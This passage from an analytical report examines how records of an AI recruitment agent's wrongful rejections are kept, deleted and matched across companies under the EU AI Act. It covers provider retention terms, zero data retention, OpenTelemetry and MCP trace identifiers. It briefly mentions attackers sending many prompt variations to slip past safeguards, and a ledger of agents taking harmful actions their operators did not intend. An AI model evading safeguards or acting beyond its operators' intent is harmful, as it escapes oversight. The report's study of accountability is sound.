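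Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. He would let a supplier exclude high-risk uses in its terms, unless it knew of such a use and had accepted it. The supplier would have to meet only those requests that the system provider needs for a specific obligation. CERRE's members, among them Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and some of them would benefit from a narrow duty. But the proposal responds to a real practical problem. An agent may choose a search engine or booking site while it is running, when nobody can negotiate a written agreement, and the company behind that service may never learn that a high-risk system has called it.

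In the recruitment case the difficulty is smaller, because the system provider chose both the model and the mail service in advance and has an account with each. But if the employer hosts the agent and pays for the model through its own account, the contract for R1 is between the employer and the model provider. The system provider is then not the model provider's customer, although it has the duty to investigate.

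The agreement would be useful to an investigator only if it committed the model provider to keep R1 for a stated time, to stop deletion as soon as the system provider reports a problem, and to release a given run's records within days. Article 25(4) does not specifically require any of these terms. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), which summarises sessions at a conference on AI governance, warns that investigating an incident may depend on contractual rights to a vendor's technical records and cooperation. It adds that existing agreements may not even give customers adequate notice when a vendor replaces the model.

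### What the rules for general-purpose models add

Article 53, in a separate chapter of the Act, requires model providers to document their models and to give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This information covers the model in general, so the system provider could learn how much text the model can process at once, but not what text it processed about applicant 217.

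Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) treats this as a separate obligation, which its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the details. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Under the code, signatories' reports should include a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must also report any failure or circumvention of their safeguards, and any pattern in their monitoring, such as near misses, that they can reasonably connect to the incident. They undertake to keep the information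 they gather for at least five years.

This helps in a major incident because it gives the company that holds R1 its own reason to preserve and examine that record. But the five-year requirement covers only what the model provider collects for a report. It doesn't require the provider to keep ordinary inference records in case one becomes relevant, and the record may be gone by the time the provider hears of an incident. The forty rejections would probably never reach this stage. The model's conclusion was sensible given the short CV it received, so nothing in the provider's own monitoring would look wrong.

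### Who decides what the log contains

The system provider designs the log, and the deployer keeps what it receives. If the log omits the converter's output, an employer that keeps every entry for ten years still cannot see that page two disappeared. The employer can rely on Article 12 of the Act, though, which requires logging that helps deployers monitor the system, and it can study the instructions for use before signing. A large employer might get an extra field added, but a small one will usually take the product as it is.

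*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs, outputs and cost of each model call. They did this partly to find bugs and partly to comply with Article 12. They could then trace errors that customers reported, but the tool recorded only which customer organisation had used the system, not which person. The study counts this as a gap, citing the rule that logs must identify the people who verify a result. That rule applies only to remote biometric identification, so most companies could leave the gap open. Closing it would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and might have raised privacy concerns. In the recruitment case, such a log would show that somebody at the employer approved forty rejections, but not who.

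Voluntary standards are more demanding on this point. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that one of them, the AI Security Verification Standard from the software security group OWASP, calls for audit logs that record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. R3 would satisfy most of that.

A paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that even a complete technical log would not be enough. Current logs focus on events in the system, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. Many serious failures, the paper argues, come from the way people and the system work together: nobody is sure who is responsible for what, or a person is supposed to check the output and does not really do so. It calls the missing evidence the "interaction-trace gap" and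 proposes a minimum set of things to record:

- when authority passes from a person to the system or back;
- what role the system was meant to have, and what role it had in practice;
- the points at which a person was supposed to exercise oversight;
- attempts to notice and correct a misunderstanding;
- signs that the person and the system had the same understanding of the task;
- who owned the final decision.

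The paper tries the scheme on an invented hiring process and on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot. R3 shows why the scheme is attractive. It records one click at 10:02:41 for forty people. An interaction log might add that the manager had the list open for eleven seconds and never looked at a CV, and that the system was officially there to "assist" but in practice decided. Those details would change how to divide the blame between the manager and the agent's designer, who gave her a list with one-line reasons and a single button.

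The paper's legal argument is less convincing. It considers logs without this material insufficient for conformity in high-risk work that people and AI do together. But Article 12 lets the provider choose which events to log, and a provider could reasonably leave out how many seconds a manager spent on a page. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar point more carefully. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and bases its criticism on Article 14, which requires systems that people can effectively oversee. A log can comply with the recording duty without showing that oversight was possible. The interaction log would not have revealed the converter fault either, so an investigator would need both it and R2.

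Deployers also fail to keep evidence that is entirely in their own hands. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, draws on readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations. He repeatedly found that deployers assumed the vendor's documents would cover them, and that they lacked five things:

- an inventory of the AI systems in use, since staff would list the obvious three or four and then remember a screening tool that HR was piloting;
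- a written and approved reason for classifying each system as high-risk or not;
- a named person with the authority to intervene, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally;
- proof that the retention policy covers the particular AI system, and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs;
- a procedure for incidents, with a threshold for suspending the system and a route for reporting.

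Sharma is a consultant who sells this kind of help, and he gives no counts. Still, the fourth item closely fits the employer in the example, which may have a retention policy that formally satisfies Article 26 but nobody in HR who can find the entry for batch-77.

### No common identifier, and no record of effects

Even if every company keeps good logs, an investigator still has to show that R1, R2, R3 and R4 concern the same email, and the Act does not require these records to share any value that would prove it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a structural problem with agents. When several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it, and the logs needed to reconstruct it are scattered among the agents. The paper proposes a protocol for passing trace information between agents but does not yet specify it formally.

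The wording of Article 12 is weaker than *Authorization Architectures* suggests when it says that reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation for high-risk systems. A provider can achieve the traceability the article requires inside its own product without being able to follow an instruction into another company's logs. However, companies do not need a law to solve this problem. The scaffold already receives an identifier with each response from the model, and often one from the tool vendor, and recording them takes very little effort.

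The same habit would help record effects. R4 and R5 fall outside the duties because other parties' systems generate them, but the scaffold can log the mail service's reply along with its own request. AAIF's guide for companies that build agents recommends recording both what the agent requested and what actually happened. For an email, the reply may show only that the service accepted the message. It will not show later events, such as a bounce or an applicant taking a worse job.

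Some information about effects may also reach the companies through the system provider's monitoring after sale and from the people affected. Under Article 26(11), an employer that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. So in 2028 applicant 217 would at least know that an AI system had assessed her, and could ask for an explanation and send in her full CV. A complaint with the two-page CV attached might do more to expose the fault than any of the logs, but this depends on applicants being willing to challenge an employer that has just rejected them.

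### Draft standards and late guidance

Technical standards could settle much of what Article 12 leaves open, but they are not finished. Two of them concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common logging capabilities and an information model for events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft, builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one relates it to the Act, so that a company that follows the European standard can benefit from a presumption of conformity.

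By June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international standard as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date in Europe. That would leave less than six months before the duties begin for recruitment systems. The presumption of conformity also requires the EU to cite the relevant standard in its Official Journal.

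The draft of May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), addresses several of the weaknesses above. It has sections on:

- how to identify the events to log, and how to reassess that choice over time;
- storage, retention, protection of the logs and privacy;
- events that help deployers to monitor a system;
- what the instructions for use should contain.

VDE, the German electrical engineering association, adds that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes in its users or environment. A converter that suddenly produces one page instead of two would be a change inside the system. None of the draft's headings concerns matching logs between companies. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so even the finished standard would probably have little effect on the mail service.

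Guidance on serious incidents is also late. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft and a reporting template for consultation on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version seems to have followed. Until one does, a system provider has to decide for itself whether forty wrongful rejections amount to a serious incident, and so whether it must investigate.

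### Harm that surfaces after six months

Applicant 217 receives her rejection in November. Suppose she hears the following June, from a former colleague who works at the company, that people with less experience got interviews. More than six months have passed by then, so the system provider and the employer may both have lawfully deleted their logs. Discrimination is especially likely to be discovered late, because it often shows only when someone compares many decisions.

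Because the retention period must suit the system's purpose, a regulator could argue that a recruitment log should last at least as long as a rejected applicant has to bring a claim. Data protection law limits how long companies can keep personal data, but it doesn't force them to delete everything at six months, and it allows them to keep data they need to establish or defend legal claims. A company could fairly easily justify keeping R2 for two years with restricted access and a documented reason, but it would have difficulty justifying keeping forty full CVs indefinitely.

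A company could also keep the times, identifiers, version numbers and page counts for several years and delete the CVs much earlier. In the recruitment case, the entry "pages in: 2, pages out: 1" would be enough to show that the converter dropped a page, even with none of the applicant's personal history on file. The investigator could still explain the rejection, though she could not rerun the application.

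### Disclosure in court under the Product Liability Directive

None of the duties described so far lets an injured person obtain a log from the company that made the agent. The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets them do so in some cases. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was at fault, and software, including AI systems, counts as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It would therefore not cover a recruitment agent already in use in November 2026, but it would cover the one in the 2028 version of the case.

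Article 9 of the Directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, Article 10 lets the court presume that the product was defective, which the defendant may try to rebut. The claimant still has to prove the damage and, in principle, that the defect caused it, though other presumptions can help with causation.

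Under the Directive, the system provider is the manufacturer of the agent, and the maker of a defective component, such as the model, can be liable alongside it. A claimant could therefore seek R2 from the system provider and R1 from the component maker, and either would face a real penalty for refusing. The Directive works separately from the AI Act's division of roles. For example, according to the online guide Agent Liability EU, when a deployer becomes the "provider" under Article 25 of the Act, the original developer can still be liable for a defective system. An employer that merely uses the agent is not a manufacturer, so a claimant could not normally use the Directive to obtain R3. National procedure would determine whether a court could order the employer to produce it.

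Another presumption in Article 10 of the Directive makes Article 12 of the AI Act more important. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. One of the Directive's recitals applies this presumption to products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. A system provider that neglected its logging function could therefore find it harder to defend itself in court, as well as facing a fine. However, the recital covers only the ability to log, not how long the company keeps the logs.

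The Directive leaves a similar gap where a log no longer exists. A company can only disclose what it has, and deleting a record after the legal minimum retention period is not obviously a refusal to disclose. A court may still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, which could help where the logs are gone. The time limits for claims also give companies a reason to keep logs longer, since a system provider that deletes its traces after six months may destroy the evidence that its agent worked properly. A claimant generally has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable, and the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

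Little of this helps applicant 217. The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely economic losses such as a missed interview, or discrimination on its own. She would have to rely on employment and equality law and on her country's rules on evidence. The disclosure rules are much more likely to help someone whose home-care agent ordered the wrong dose of a medicine, or whose photographs an agent erased.

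## How long each company keeps its records: published terms and surveys

A right to obtain a record is useful only while the record exists. Under their published terms, the largest model providers usually keep the text that passes through their APIs for 30 to 55 days, far less than the six months that the Act requires of system providers and deployers. The model providers keep records longer mainly when they suspect misuse or the law requires it. The forty rejections would not look like misuse, so OpenAI or Anthropic would delete the inference records from Tuesday 10 November by about 10 December.

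### What the model providers keep

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks on them. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Many applications leave a second copy, because OpenAI's Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

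Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Ezell and colleagues reported the same 30-day default and two-year limit for violations in August 2025.

The terms have since changed for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2 and requires their prompts and outputs to be kept for at least 30 days, then deleted automatically. For other Claude models, 30 days is the maximum. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default unless they come from a Covered Model, which seems to conflict with its standard 30-day setting. If the recruitment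 agent ran on an older model, an investigator could not count on finding R1 at Anthropic.

Google's retention periods depend on how the customer buys the model. For developers who use the Gemini API directly, Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs for 55 days, according to its document *Abuse monitoring*. In the recruitment case, that would preserve R1 until 4 January.

The rule for most Gemini models on Google Cloud is narrower. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. An ordinary request to screen a CV would therefore probably leave no abuse log. Customers can keep their own log of requests and responses, but this feature is off by default, according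 to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

Cloud platforms also sell other companies' models, which can change who holds R1. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models on its platform. When a customer uses a Covered Model through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the retained data stays in Amazon's environment. If the system provider in the recruitment case rented its model this way, an investigator might well need to request R1 from the cloud platform rather than the model's developer.

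### Zero data retention

All three companies offer approved customers zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering a request. R1 then exists only if the customer saves a copy.

A few records remain even under zero data retention (ZDR). Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* says that Google clears the content and identifying details, such as IP addresses and account IDs, before it writes the log. The remaining entry is therefore almost useless for finding a particular request. Google Cloud still records token counts and response times when customers use OpenAI models on its platform under ZDR. In the recruitment case, a token count might suggest that the model had received only one page of a two-page CV.

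Suspicion of misuse can override zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ZDR, and it can keep the text of a session they flag for up to two years. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from specific customers for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and review whatever its classifiers flag.

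Zero data retention (ZDR) also doesn't cover every feature. OpenAI's hosted agents and most uses of Anthropic's Managed Agents are not eligible, because the service has to store the state of the task. A company that has negotiated ZDR for its model calls may therefore still have complete agent transcripts on the same provider's servers. Those transcripts would help an investigator, though the company's privacy officer may not know they exist.

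### Moving the inference record to the customer

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says it did so because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that the change would be unpopular and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

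OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can investigate in its own systems and decide whether to share anything.

Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes objections from banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. A company that lets another firm store its data has to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Many also have to follow rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began to introduce a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud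 accounts, under their own encryption keys. The system is free, but customers pay for the storage. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for internal applications.

These systems could change the legal position described earlier. If the system provider is the customer and stores the inference records in its own cloud account, R1 is arguably "under its control". Article 19 would then require the system provider to keep R1 for at least six months if the agent is high-risk. The system provider would also have the model's input alongside its own trace, making the converter fault much easier to find.

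The drawback is that the same company would hold both records. When the model provider holds R1, the system provider cannot edit it, so an investigator can use it to check the system provider's account. Under the new arrangements, the investigator might have to get both records from the system provider, and nothing in the announcements obliges a customer to share its records with an outside party.

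Neither company designed its retention rules for accidents. Anthropic explains why it needs to look at several weeks of traffic together, but not why 30 days is the right number. A malfunction like the converter fault may take months to discover.

### Agent platforms and tools

Model providers also run agent platforms, where they host both the model and the scaffold and so may store the agent trace. Retention periods vary much more there than for API calls. OpenAI keeps the state of its hosted agents, and Anthropic the transcripts of its Managed Agents, until the customer deletes them. For business customers whose staff run the coding agent Claude Code or the office agent Cowork on their own computers, Anthropic stores session transcripts for six years by default.

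At the other extreme, Google keeps session data for seven days from Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. CodeMender, its agent that finds and fixes software flaws, clears the source code within seconds of finishing and deletes the rest of the record after seven days. If a CodeMender fix broke a customer's website two weeks later, Google would no longer have the session record.

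Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period. If an administrator shortens that period, the system schedules all data older than the new limit for permanent deletion as soon as the change is saved. An administrator could therefore destroy years of evidence by changing one setting, without knowing about the incident.

The model providers' terms set no general retention period for the tool vendor's record (R4). Agents often reach outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI tells customers that MCP servers are third-party services with their own retention policies, and Anthropic gives similar advice about outside tools and websites. A system provider may therefore have to read separate terms for each tool its agent uses.

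Google publishes retention periods for some tools because it supplies them itself. If a developer lets Gemini search the web or use Google Maps through the Gemini API, Google keeps the prompts, context and output for 30 days, and the developer cannot switch this off. On Google Cloud, Google keeps web search queries for three days and does not associate them with a customer, so nobody could match them to a particular run.

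The table compares these periods with the Act's minimum. The Act does not require model providers or tool vendors to keep these records, so a "no" in the last column does not mean the company has broken the law.

| Service | Record | Default period | What changes it | At least six months by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses in abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; no content under ZDR | No |
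| Anthropic API, most models | Inputs and outputs | Deleted within 30 days | Up to two years if flagged; otherwise nothing under ZDR | No |
| Anthropic API, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days, then deleted | Longer for safety investigations or legal reasons; customer storage or temporary ZDR for some | No |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | No content under ZDR | No |
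| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts only | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt | No |
| Google Cloud, most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | ZDR for some models, if the developer approves | No |
| OpenAI hosted agents and Claude Managed Agents | Agent state or session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them | The customer's decision | Only if the customer keeps them |
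| Claude Code and Cowork, local business sessions | Session transcripts | Six years | The customer can set another period; no capture under ZDR | Yes |
| Google Deep Research | Prompts and session data | Seven days | The customer can delete them sooner | No |
| Google Search through the Gemini API | Prompts, context and output | 30 days | The customer cannot switch storage off | No |
| Google Search through Google Cloud | Queries not linked to a customer | Up to three days | The customer cannot switch storage off | No |

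A system provider that must keep logs for six months can't rely on most of these services to store them that long, so it has to save its own copies. This is technically easy because the provider's scaffold sends every prompt and receives every response.

### How much companies keep of their own logs

The published terms do not show what deployers and system providers do with the logs on their own servers, but one survey gives a rough idea. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it in January and February 2026 for Dynatrace, which sells log management software. The 450 respondents were senior managers responsible for log management at companies with annual revenue of at least $750 million.

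Dynatrace's *State of Log Management in 2026* reports that "50% of organizations exclude 86% of logs on average to manage costs". Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* explains that these companies drop the logs or never collect them. The trade publication Gulf Industry left out the "50%" and reported that organisations exclude an average of 86% of their log data. If the other half of the companies excluded nothing, the average for the whole sample would be 43%, not 86%.

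The survey covers logs of all kinds, including many repetitive messages from servers and networks. A company could discard 86% of its logs and still keep every agent trace, so the figure is weak evidence of how often records about agents disappear. But the pressure to cut costs probably does affect agent records. Respondents reported that AI had increased the volume of their logs and similar data by 93% in a year, and 67% told Dynatrace that their older logging tools cost more than they were worth.

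Help Net Security also points out that the people who delete logs often work in different teams from those who need them. In the recruitment case, the employer's IT department might shorten the retention period to meet a spending target without knowing that HR would need the entry for batch-77.

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports Manifold's analysis of 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies gave the exact model and version in 12% of the cases (about seven) and fully disclosed the root cause in 24% (about 14).

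If the public learns of the incident 70 days after the first action, a model provider that deletes records after 30 days will have deleted the record of that action 40 days earlier. With Google's 55-day period, the record will have been gone for 15 days. A log kept for six months would still have more than three months left before deletion.

However, companies usually discover an incident before they disclose it. A company that notices a problem on day five can copy all the relevant logs and still wait until day 70 to publish anything, so the ledger does not show how often evidence was lost. The delay matters more to outside parties, who may first hear of the incident when the company announces it and then have to rely on someone else having saved the records.

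The ledger also includes only cases that became public, and when a company doesn't name the model version, readers cannot tell whether it lost the information or withheld it. Manifold and Dynatrace both sell products in this field and benefit if customers believe they know too little about their own systems.

### The case for keeping less

Even so, keeping everything would be a poor solution. The recruitment agent's logs contain the career histories of 260 people, most of whom will never dispute the decision. Each additional month of stored logs increases the amount of personal data that a hacker or a curious employee could find.

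Stored records also expose a company to demands from courts. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to search the logs for answers that reproduced their articles. The order applied to ChatGPT's consumer users and most API customers, and it included conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

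OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The order shows that a very large provider can suspend deletion when it has to, although it could not restore data OpenAI had already deleted. It also gives businesses a reason to prefer ZDR, since the order did not cover API customers with that arrangement.

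One compromise is to delete logs quickly but stop deleting them as soon as anyone suspects an incident. This protects most people's privacy and costs little, but it works only if someone suspects the incident early and knows where the logs are. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says that when employees have used AI tools without approval, firewall records of connections to AI services are often gone before her team arrives. She says some clients have searched for three days before finding that they never stored the logs.

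In the recruitment case, the employer could freeze R3 on its own but would need other companies' help to preserve the rest. The providers' standard terms allow longer retention for misuse, safety and legal reasons, but none of these obviously covers a customer's request to preserve ordinary records. The system provider would need a contract term for such requests, and Anthropic's terms expressly allow for a different agreement.

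Companies can also remove sensitive content and keep the rest. Deleting the CVs but keeping the identifiers and page counts would preserve the evidence of the converter fault, and each entry would take up far less space than the text of a CV. Google's version of ZDR would not help an investigator, because it removes the identifiers along with the text.

A third option is to keep records longer where more can go wrong. Anthropic and Google Cloud already vary their logging by model, with stricter terms for the most capable ones. A system provider could vary it by tool, keeping logs of web searches for a week and logs of payments, deletions and rejection emails for two years. It would have to apply the longer period to the whole run that led to the action, because the fault may be in a tool that few people would have listed as risky, such as the file converter behind the forty rejections.

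## Matching records across companies: identifiers and trace formats

The model provider's log may hold thousands of calls from the same Tuesday, and the mail service's log may hold thousands of emails, so an investigator first has to find the entries that belong together. For applicant 217, R1 and R2 share the identifier toolu_01Kd3. The other three records have only their own identifiers (batch-77, req-9f2c and mail-7731), and the AI Act does not require a shared identifier.

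Engineers had this problem long before AI agents, because one click on a website can trigger requests to dozens of services. They usually solve it with a correlation identifier, a value passed along with a request so that each system along the way can record it in its own log.

### How an identifier travels, and where it gets lost

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a common format for such identifiers. Software adds a line called "traceparent" to the header of an HTTP request, the kind of request that browsers and most APIs use. One of the standard's examples is `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`, which has four parts:

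- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 characters are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole chain of requests.
- The next 16 are the parent ID, which identifies the caller's current step and changes at each stage.
- `01` means that the caller may have recorded the request, which is a hint to the next service to record it too.

In the best case, the recruitment agent's scaffold creates a trace ID when it starts on applicant 217, records it in R2 and sends it with the model call at 09:14. The model provider records it in R1. At 10:02 the scaffold sends the same trace ID, with a new parent ID, to the mail service, which records it in R4. An investigator could then find all three records by searching for that trace ID.

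This can fail as early as the model API. The standard requires a service that receives the header to pass it on with outgoing requests, but doesn't require the service to save it where anyone could search for it later. A service may also discard the trace ID it receives and start a new trace. W3C advises public APIs to be cautious because an attacker could send many unrelated requests with the same trace ID and make the logs useless, or mark every request for recording and overload the service. In the recruitment case, losing the trace ID here would do little harm because the model provider returns its own identifiers, msg_01Vx8 and toolu_01Kd3, which the scaffold can save.

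The wait for approval is a bigger risk. The hiring manager's click reaches the system provider 48 minutes later as a new request from her browser, and tracing software would normally give it a new trace ID. If the scaffold keeps using that ID, all forty emails go out under it instead of under the IDs of the runs that led to them. To keep the link, the scaffold has to save the original trace ID with each waiting email, and the entry for batch-77 has to list the forty runs.

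The mail service may also start a new trace, in which case R4 would share no trace ID with R2 unless the mail service logged both the old ID and the new one. W3C mentions restarting traces at the border with external services as a way to limit what outsiders can learn, but it asks companies to keep restarts to a minimum.

The header would not reach the applicant's mailbox in any case, because the standard defines it only for HTTP and mail servers pass messages to each other over a different protocol, SMTP. But emails normally have their own identifier, the Message-ID, which the recipient can find in the message's full headers. If mail-7731 is the Message-ID and the mail service logged it beside req-9f2c, the investigator can match R4 to R5 exactly.

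An identifier is no use if nobody recorded the request. Recording every request on a busy system takes a lot of resources, so some tracing tools keep only a sample. W3C gives the example of one trace in 100, chosen at random. At that rate, the system provider's tracing tool would have a 33% chance of keeping at least one of the forty rejections. If the mail service took its own random sample of one in 100, the chance that both companies kept any given trace would be one in 10,000. The final part of the header lets the mail service keep the same requests as the scaffold, but the mail service does not have to do so.

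### What OpenTelemetry records by default

A trace ID links records but does not determine what they contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, develops common formats for recording what software does. The basic unit in these formats is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for model calls and tool calls. The table gives the main ones as of April 2026.

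| Status of the field | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, name of provider | Type of operation |
| Required if available | Conversation identifier, model requested | – |
| Recommended | Response identifier, model that answered, token counts | Tool name, tool call identifier |
| Off unless the developer turns it on | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

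If the system provider followed these defaults, R2 would be easy to match. It would record which model the scaffold called, the number of input tokens, msg_01Vx8, toolu_01Kd3 and the name of the email tool, but not the CV, the stated reason or the text of the email. An investigator could use the identifiers to request the missing text from the model provider, but the provider may well have deleted R1 by then.

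OpenTelemetry has good reasons for this choice, since prompts and outputs are often large and contain personal data, and companies may need to restrict access to them more than to ordinary technical logs. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the span. However, its documentation still lists a common format for these references as future work, so one company's tool may not be able to follow references written by another's.

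Neither kind of span covers the file converter, because it runs before the model call and is not a tool that the model chose. The system provider's developers would have to add a span for it. A span may also name the wrong provider, which could lead an investigator to ask the wrong company for R1. OpenTelemetry warns that this can happen because many platforms offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. The server address, a recommended field, may help identify the actual provider.

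These conventions may still change. The April version had the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, says the conventions in the new repository are still in development and advises companies to keep track of which version they use.

### What a tool request carries under MCP

If the mail service offers its tool through MCP, the requests follow Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), which requires each one to have an ID. The ID only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client can reuse the ID "2" many times a day. An investigator who searched R4 for it might find thousands of entries.

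Each request should also include the name and version of the software that sent it. The sender supplies this name, and the protocol does not verify it, so the mail service could treat the name as evidence that a recruitment agent had called, but not as proof.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification reserves a place for the W3C trace ID in the request's metadata, so the ID can be passed along even when MCP runs over something other than HTTP. Including the ID is optional. According to the proposal that documented this practice, some software, including the C# toolkit, already worked this way. The proposal was meant to stop developers from choosing different names for the same field, which would have prevented records from being matched.

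Whether a request includes a trace ID depends on the developer's setup. Docker's agent has a package that passes the ID on through MCP but does nothing when tracing is off, according to pkg.go.dev (2026). According to a code review reproduced on vat.pages.dev, a proposed change to the Python toolkit wrote no trace ID unless the developer had also installed OpenTelemetry's software.

MCP's release of 28 July 2026 made some records harder to match because it removed the session identifier, a value shared by several calls from the same client. The change lets any server answer any request, which makes large services easier to run (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that needs to connect several calls must now issue its own reference, such as a draft number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. An investigator could use that reference just as well, but OpenTelemetry leaves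 arguments out of the trace by default.

Retries also complicate matching. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires a client that loses its connection before receiving an answer to resend the request under a new ID. If the mail service had already sent the first rejection, applicant 217 would get two, and R4 would contain two requests with different IDs. The same trace ID in both would show that they came from the same run.

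The July release also deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which lets a tool send log messages to the client that called it. The feature could have put part of the mail service's record into the system provider's own trace. It still works, but a tool may now send log messages only if the client asks for them in its request. MCP's maintainers can remove the feature from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) register of deprecated features.

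The Model Context Protocol proposal to retire Logging argues that it duplicated mature tools and gave developers extra work for little benefit. That is reasonable for Logging as a debugging tool, but the suggested replacement for a remote service is OpenTelemetry, and the mail service decides where its OpenTelemetry data goes. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for Python developers, confirms that the protocol itself has no replacement for Logging.

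### Matching by customer and time

Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match entries by customer and time. Suppose the system provider had not saved msg_01Vx8 or toolu_01Kd3. R2 shows a response from the model at 09:14:09, and the investigator wants to find the call in the model provider's log. The two companies' clocks agree to within 5 seconds, so the right entry is between 09:14:04 and 09:14:14.

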